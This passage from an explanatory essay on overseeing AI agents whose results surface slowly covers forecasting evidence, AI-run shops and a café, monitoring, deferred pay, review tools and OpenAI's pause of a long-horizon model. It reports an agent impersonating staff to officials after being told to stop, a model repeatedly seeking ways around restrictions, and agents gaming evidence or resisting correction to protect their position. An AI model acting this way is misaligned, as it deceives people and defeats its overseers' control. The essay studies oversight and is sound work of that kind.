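There is much less evidence about forecasts over many years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if people have stopped collecting the relevant data.

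Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored some forecasts that avoided these problems. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they had also estimated the chance that certain borders would change. The paper uses the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

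On nuclear weapons, experts scored better than non-experts, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, experts scored slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within chance. Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. By the study's estimates, moving from a 5-year to a 25-year forecast added about 0.04 to the score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders. So accurate forecasts decades ahead are possible on some subjects, but being an expert doesn't guarantee them.

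The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they made quick guesses. They had an easier job than most overseers would have, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status on the nuclear list, so the experts' advantage there depends heavily on those three countries.

The forecasters also predicted events, while an overseer has to predict the effects of an action. Someone could correctly forecast that 70% of new staff will stay for a year without knowing whether a new interview method would change that figure. The experiments DellaVigna and colleagues studied did involve predicting the effects of actions, but in the key-pressing task the results arrived almost immediately. Neither kind of study has produced much evidence on how well people predict the effects of actions years ahead.

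### AI forecasters

AI systems could give foresight approval for far more steps than people have time to rate, and they have become much better forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest difference could easily be due to chance. On another test, ForecastBench, AI models have likely matched superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

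Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer contest. Adding more bots didn't help either, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. A company that wants good approval from AI forecasters therefore needs to find out which are accurate before averaging them.

The main limitation is that Metaculus's contest questions are all short-term, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is right about this. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring questions concerned events from January to May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter.

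An AI system that forecasts as well as professionals a few months ahead may also do so ten years ahead, but nobody can score today's forecasts for 2036 yet. Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before 2010 and score its forecasts for 2020. They would have to make sure the training data contained no later information, and the model would have less text to learn from than current models do.

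### Comparing the methods

Each method replaces the missing outcome with a different kind of knowledge, and each leaves different failures.

| Method | What the overseer needs to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training on real outcomes | How things turned out, and how much of that the agent caused | Training takes far too long, and the agent may distort the evidence |
| Practising on short tasks | How to judge the short tasks | The agent's skill carries over, but it pursues the wrong goal |
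| Process supervision | What a good step looks like | Sensible steps lead to a bad result, or early steps make later ratings easier to win |
| MONA | Which steps will be useful later | The agent cheats within one step, misses good strategies or repeats the overseer's mistakes |
| Hindsight simulation | How actions lead to results, in enough detail to simulate them | The agent finds plans that the simulator overrates, or causes harm that it leaves out |

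Developers can combine these methods. A company might start with an agent that has practised on short tasks, train it with MONA on small steps, and use simulations to help overseers think through the consequences before approving. This would reduce several of the failures in the table, but the agent would still learn any mistakes the overseers and the simulator share.

Real outcomes can help correct those mistakes even when they arrive too late to train the agent directly. If overseers write down a forecast for each important step, the company can compare the forecasts with what happened two years later and give more weight to the most accurate overseers. It should score the forecasts against records that the agent doesn't control. Otherwise it would favour overseers who are good at predicting the agent's tricks, as in the prediction market, and their approval would teach the agent to use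 those tricks.

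## How can an agent be overseen while its results are still unknown?

A company that checks its overseers' forecasts after two years still has to decide every month until then whether to leave its agent in charge. Developers have begun to gain experience with this kind of oversight by letting agents run small businesses. Much of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses and observes what they do.

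### Shops and a café run by AI agents

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. In the second phase, according to Anthropic (2025), newer models ran the shop, it expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Weekly profit was a sensible measure, but it left out much of what the agents were doing. Anthropic had added an AI chief executive to make the shopkeeping agent stricter about money. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But counting only discounts would have overrated the chief executive, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item.

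The profit figure also could not include mistakes that people caught in time. Both agents were ready to fix a price for a large purchase of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeping agent also offered to hire an employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. If either deal had gone ahead, the cost might have come long after the week's accounts closed.

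It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and its employees grew tired of pressing the shop for discounts.

Assessments of an AI-run café in Stockholm have depended heavily on when they were made. An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, hires the staff and orders the stock. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported revenue of more than $4,000 in the first 14 days. By June, the starting funds of 300,000 kronor had shrunk to 18,486, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the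 café took in.

The first two figures were misleading. Mona had sold one customer 300 coffees to give away for $952, and had charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it. If the $4,000 includes those deals, they made up nearly a third of it. The June balance, by contrast, made the café look worse than it was, because much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) had noted in May. The November figures are more informative because they cover ordinary trading seven months after the café opened.

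None of these numbers measures how the agent treated other people. PYMNTS also reported that Mona impersonated staff when dealing with licensing officials, and did so again after being told to stop.

Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. In August it had made sales but no profit, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A month later, Schäfer wrote in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was still losing money but its staff were content. Many new shops lose money in their first months, so these losses are weak evidence of how the shop will have done by the end of the lease.

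The agent Luna wrote an attendance policy that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna no longer had the policy in its memory. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna acted only after the lab told it to search its memory and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after more prompting. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

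The lab was right to step in, but its help makes the agent harder to judge. If the dismissal turns out to be good for the shop, some of the credit belongs to the person who asked the leading question. An evaluator who reads only "Luna dismissed a persistently late employee" would conclude that the agent can enforce its own rules, even though it had failed to for weeks.

### Monitoring committees and staged authority

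Medicine has long had to manage this kind of uncertainty. Drug developers usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then several thousand. In large trials, an independent monitoring committee reviews the results during the trial. The doctors and the manufacturer normally can't see results by group, so they can't change their behaviour in response or stop the trial when the results happen to look good.

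The committee also needs to set rules in advance, because frequent checks produce false alarms. If a drug has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5% standard at each of five evenly spaced checks, it has about a 14% chance of declaring an effect at some point. A common remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires very strong evidence early on. With five checks, the result must be about 4.6 standard errors from zero at the first, 3.2 at the second, 2.6 at the third, 2.3 at the fourth and 2.0 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence when a drug appears harmful.

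The arrhythmia trial is good evidence that such monitoring works, since it stopped two lethal drugs. But the committee had hundreds of patients in each group and an outcome that nobody could dispute. A company with one agent and one set of yearly results has nothing comparable, so a statistical stopping rule for the agent's overall performance would rarely trigger in time. The rule is more useful for tasks the agent does often, such as repairs, where the company can count how many fail within a month.

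The committee's independence is easier to copy. A manager who championed the agent shouldn't decide whether it stays. The company can also hide some of the committee's measurements from the agent, so it has less opportunity to optimise for them.

Starting small limits the damage from early mistakes, but only if each stage lasts long enough for mistakes to appear. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to £10,000 in its first quarter and doubles the limit after every quarter without a visible problem. If the first quarter's mistakes take two years to surface, the company will have doubled the limit eight times, to £2.56 million, before it sees them.

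A large number of small successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. By the rule of three, 300 purchases without a serious mistake are still compatible with a serious mistake rate of one in 100. The record also covers only small purchases, and an agent that buys printer paper flawlessly might still misjudge a ten-year lease.

### Approval before irreversible acts

Limiting an agent's irreversible actions helps when its mistakes surface slowly. A company can let the agent act freely when an action is easy to reverse, such as buying a software subscription that can be cancelled next month, and require a person's approval when it isn't, such as sending an email or demolishing a building. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues for keeping people involved in outgoing actions that affect others.

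Such a rule can require little human review. The agent described earlier took 98 actions, and a person would have had to approve only two of them, including the message to the wrong recipient.

Approval still relies on the overseer's foresight, and a series of small reversible choices can add up to something irreversible. For example, a company can easily reverse one decision not to take on a trainee, but it can't easily reverse five years of such decisions. The approval rule therefore needs to cover the running total of an agent's choices as well as each single choice.

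Another way to limit harm is to protect the people affected by the agent's decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. This makes the experiment safer, but less like a business in which the agent's judgement determines people's income.

### Surveillance after approval

Even a long trial misses rare harms, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug or vaccine goes on sale. This monitoring succeeded with RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that American regulators licensed in August 1998 to prevent severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 on placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance.

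By July 1999 a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage in vaccinated infants, and health officials told doctors to suspend vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants, which the original trials were far too small to detect.

Surveillance worked quickly here because the blockage is unusual in infants and tended to appear within two weeks of a dose, so doctors could suspect a connection. The harm from rofecoxib was neither unusual in the patients who took it nor concentrated soon after a dose.

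Companies can collect reports about AI agents in the same way. According to Willison's post, baristas at the Stockholm café filled a "Hall of Shame" shelf with strange things the agent, Mona, had ordered, after it bought 120 eggs though the café had no stove. Starbucks gave up an automated inventory system after nine months, following reports of inaccuracies (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*).

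Staff could see these mistakes, like eggs on a shelf. Nobody would notice a slightly overpriced supply contract and add it to the Hall of Shame, and an applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects has no way to know that the decision was wrong. A company has to look for such errors deliberately, for example by having a person reassess a random sample of rejected applicants.

Surveillance is less useful for agents than for drugs. A pill sold in its fifth year is chemically the same as in its first, so safety evidence accumulates. But a company may replace the model behind its agent several times in five years, so five years of clean reports might include only three months with the current model. One response is to treat a major upgrade as a new product and return the agent to tighter limits for a while, though competitive pressure will make that unpopular.

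### Comparison groups that last for years

Reports can reveal unusual events, but to detect a change in common ones, evaluators need to withhold the action from some people or places, which is difficult to do for long enough. In 1986, The Gambia began to introduce a vaccine against hepatitis B, a virus that can cause liver cancer decades after infection. The vaccine could not reach the whole country at once, so researchers introduced it in a random order over four years. About 120,000 infants were born in that period, and roughly half received the vaccine. Researchers could compare cancer rates in the two groups some thirty years later.

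This design is easier to defend than withholding a vaccine that the country could have given to everyone. It also preserves the comparison after the rollout ends, because children born too early for the rollout never received the vaccine as infants.

More often, delaying the start for some participants allows only a short comparison. Mexico's cash-transfer programme PROGRESA randomly assigned 506 villages to start early or late, but the late villages joined within about two years. After that, researchers could only compare families who had received payments for longer with families who had received them for less time. The experiment therefore couldn't show how children would have fared if they had grown up without the programme.

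A company can assign a random tenth of its work to people instead of the agent. If it spends £20 million a year and the agent would save 5%, leaving £2 million of that spending to people costs £100,000 a year in lost savings. That seems a fair price for knowing whether the savings are real. The arrangement also keeps some employees in practice, so the company can stop the agent without relearning the work.

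Comparing the agent with a human team fails if the agent's work affects the team's. If the agent signs up all the best contractors, the team will do worse than it would have done without the agent, and the agent will look better than it is. Managers may also end the comparison as soon as the agent looks good, which is when the long-run evidence starts to become useful.

### Deferred pay and clawback

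Banks face a version of this problem with their own staff. A loan can earn a fee today and default in four years, after the banker has spent the bonus. Regulators therefore make banks defer part of the bonus. European Union rules require banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, for at least four years, or five for senior managers at significant banks. The share rises to 60% for very large bonuses. Some small banks and small bonuses are exempt. Banks must also be able to cancel deferred pay or claw back bonuses already paid. Britain cut its minimum deferral period for senior bankers to four years in October 2025.

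In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp work out how long to defer pay. Waiting longer reveals more about what a banker did, but people value delayed pay less, so the bank has to promise more of it.

A simple example shows how the two effects balance. Suppose a banker can gain £100,000 now by being careless, which creates a hidden fault. A quarter of the remaining hidden faults surface each year, and the banker loses the bonus if the fault surfaces before payment. The banker also values money 10% less for each year of waiting. A bonus of £b, paid after t years, deters carelessness if

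b × 0.9ᵗ × (1 − 0.75ᵗ) ≥ 100,000

| Years until payment | Share of faults that have surfaced | Smallest bonus that deters carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | £444,000 |
| 3 | 58% | £237,000 |
| 5 | 76% | £222,000 |
| 10 | 94% | £304,000 |

The cheapest deferral is about five years. If only 5% of the remaining faults surface each year, the cheapest deferral is about eight years, the bonus has to be £690,000, and only a third of the faults have surfaced by the time it is paid. So when harms surface slowly, deferred pay becomes very expensive, and even the cheapest deferral pays out before most of the evidence is available.

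Very long compulsory deferral of pay can also make risk management less careful. In later work on banking rules, Hoffmann and colleagues found that strict requirements can have this effect because a bank may settle for less care when good incentives cost too much.

Evidence on clawback is mixed as well. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found that American companies that adopted clawback rules manipulated their accounts less but manipulated real spending more, for example by cutting research. Clawback rules usually apply when a company has to correct its accounts, and cutting research doesn't require a correction.

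Deferred pay works only on someone who cares about the later payment. A hiring agent doesn't spend money, and it may have no stake in anything that happens after its assignment ends. A developer could try to train an agent to care about a score it will receive in five years, but this would give it a reason to protect its position and influence the records the score is based on, which is the incentive that MONA was designed to remove.

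The company that supplies the agent does care about money, so a customer could hold back 40% of the fee until the results arrive. This would encourage the supplier to test for slow harms and report them. The supplier will want more money for waiting, as the banker does. It might also go bankrupt, or argue that the customer's own decisions caused the bad results. With no comparison group, a court might find that argument hard to reject.

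### Records and tools for reviewing long runs

To settle such a dispute, or to learn from a bad result, someone has to reconstruct what the agent knew when it acted. The records should include the options it rejected and what it expected from the one it chose, along with the date and model version. Luna's lost policy is a reason to store them outside the agent's memory. Saved copies of the agent also allow the reruns discussed earlier.

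Complete records of an agent's work are of little use to overseers who can't read them all. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the lab could follow almost every customer conversation at its vending machines, but could not keep reading all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other. The lab added other AI agents to watch for problems.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reading very long transcripts. The tool places recorded events, such as messages from people and the launch of helper agents, on one timeline. AI models then label what the agent was doing in each phase, and a reviewer can trace every label back to the original text.

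The researchers used it on a run in which an agent had to produce a machine learning paper. The agent launched 79 helpers, which produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper could easily have missed that gap.

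Pilditch and colleagues caution that several models may agree on a label and all be wrong, so agreement doesn't replace a check by a human expert. They also note that the labels for helper agents come from the agents' instructions, so they may not match what the agents did.

Another approach is to pick out the few decisions that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this for software projects. In one part, they removed several requirements from a project's instructions and asked a monitoring model to find the choices in the code that the instructions no longer covered. A removed requirement might be how to score unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking. In another part, the monitor had to find the choices that real users later objected to, using only the record from before the objection.

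The method groups evidence from the code or the transcript by the behaviour it relates to, and links each group to its source. On the missing requirements, it improved the scores of seven of the eight models tested. The best score rose from 0.49 to 0.56, where 1 would mean finding every such choice with no false alarms. This helps a busy reviewer, but someone who checked only the decisions on the monitor's list would still miss many important ones.

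The user objections in this test all came during the same working session, so the data would not include a choice that nobody questioned at the time but that causes trouble two years later. Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers are replacing final scores with ratings of individual steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. If both kinds of rating rest on the same idea of progress and that idea is wrong, an agent can score well in evaluation for the same mistaken reason it scored well in training.

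### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI put several of these ideas into practice with a model that can work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first gave a limited number of its own staff access and monitored the model. The model sometimes kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but added up to something people would not have approved. OpenAI's tests before release had not detected this behaviour.

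OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. The company then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

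This is a good argument for starting with limited access, since a pause was possible only because few people depended on the model. The replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had built the safeguards with the replayed incidents in mind. The monitor also looks for signs that the model is breaking rules, so it would not detect a bad long-term plan that breaks none.

### A city's maintenance budget

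Suppose a city puts an agent in charge of spending £20 million a year on its roads, drains and bridges for three years. The agent chooses the jobs and hires the contractors. An engineer must approve any contract above £50,000 and any decision to postpone work on a bridge. The city leaves 400 of its 4,000 road sections, chosen at random, to its existing engineers, who get the same budget per kilometre as the agent.

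Before the agent starts, the city surveys every road, sets the review dates, and writes down which results would lead it to reduce the agent's authority. Otherwise officials could time a review to get the conclusion they wanted. At the Stockholm café, a review after two weeks would have led to a very different conclusion from one after seven months.

| Review | What the city can check | What it still doesn't know |
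|---|---|---|
| One month | Whether the jobs happened, whether the payments match, and whether the agent kept within its limits | Whether the repairs will last, and whether these were the right jobs |
| One year | How many repairs survived a winter, and what they cost compared with the engineers' | Whether the agent saved money by skipping preventive work |
| Three years | The condition of the roads in a second full survey, including tests of their strength | How the drains will cope with a severe storm, and what has happened to the risk of a bridge failure |

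After one month, inspectors visit 60 randomly chosen jobs that the agent has recorded as complete. If all 60 are genuine, the city can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the records are false. The city should get the payment figures from its bank, not from the agent's reports.

At one year, the comparison with the engineers' 400 sections can usually detect a difference of about 0.15 SD in road condition, which is precise enough to be useful, if chance affects each section independently. If the city had instead compared ten whole districts run by engineers with thirty run by the agent, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 1 SD or more. But comparing sections won't reveal effects on the whole city, such as a contractor raising prices for everyone.

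The greatest danger at this point is that an agent will save money now by creating a larger bill later. Suppose the engineers used to seal 50 kilometres of sound road a year to keep water out, at £30,000 per kilometre. An agent that stops doing this saves £4.5 million over three years, and the roads look the same. If each of the 150 unsealed kilometres needs £200,000 of extra repairs about eight years from now, the bill will be £30 million. The agent would still score well on potholes and spending at every review. An engineer who asked how many kilometres it had sealed would find the problem in the first year, because people already know what happens to unsealed roads.

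By the third year, the city can measure how far each road bends under a heavy load, which helps predict how long it will last. The drains are harder to judge. If they must withstand a storm that comes once in 30 years on average, there is only about a 10% chance that one came during the agent's three years.

Bridge maintenance is even harder to judge by results. Suppose the city has 50 bridges, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. Under good management, there is an 86% chance of no failures in three years. If neglect triples the risk, that chance is still 64%. Three years without a failure is therefore very weak evidence that the agent looked after the bridges, so the city has to rely on inspections by engineers who know what corrosion leads to.

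The agent's contract ends after three years, but its results keep arriving. The city can go on surveying both sets of roads for another decade if it has recorded which 400 sections the engineers managed and hasn't let the next agent take them over.
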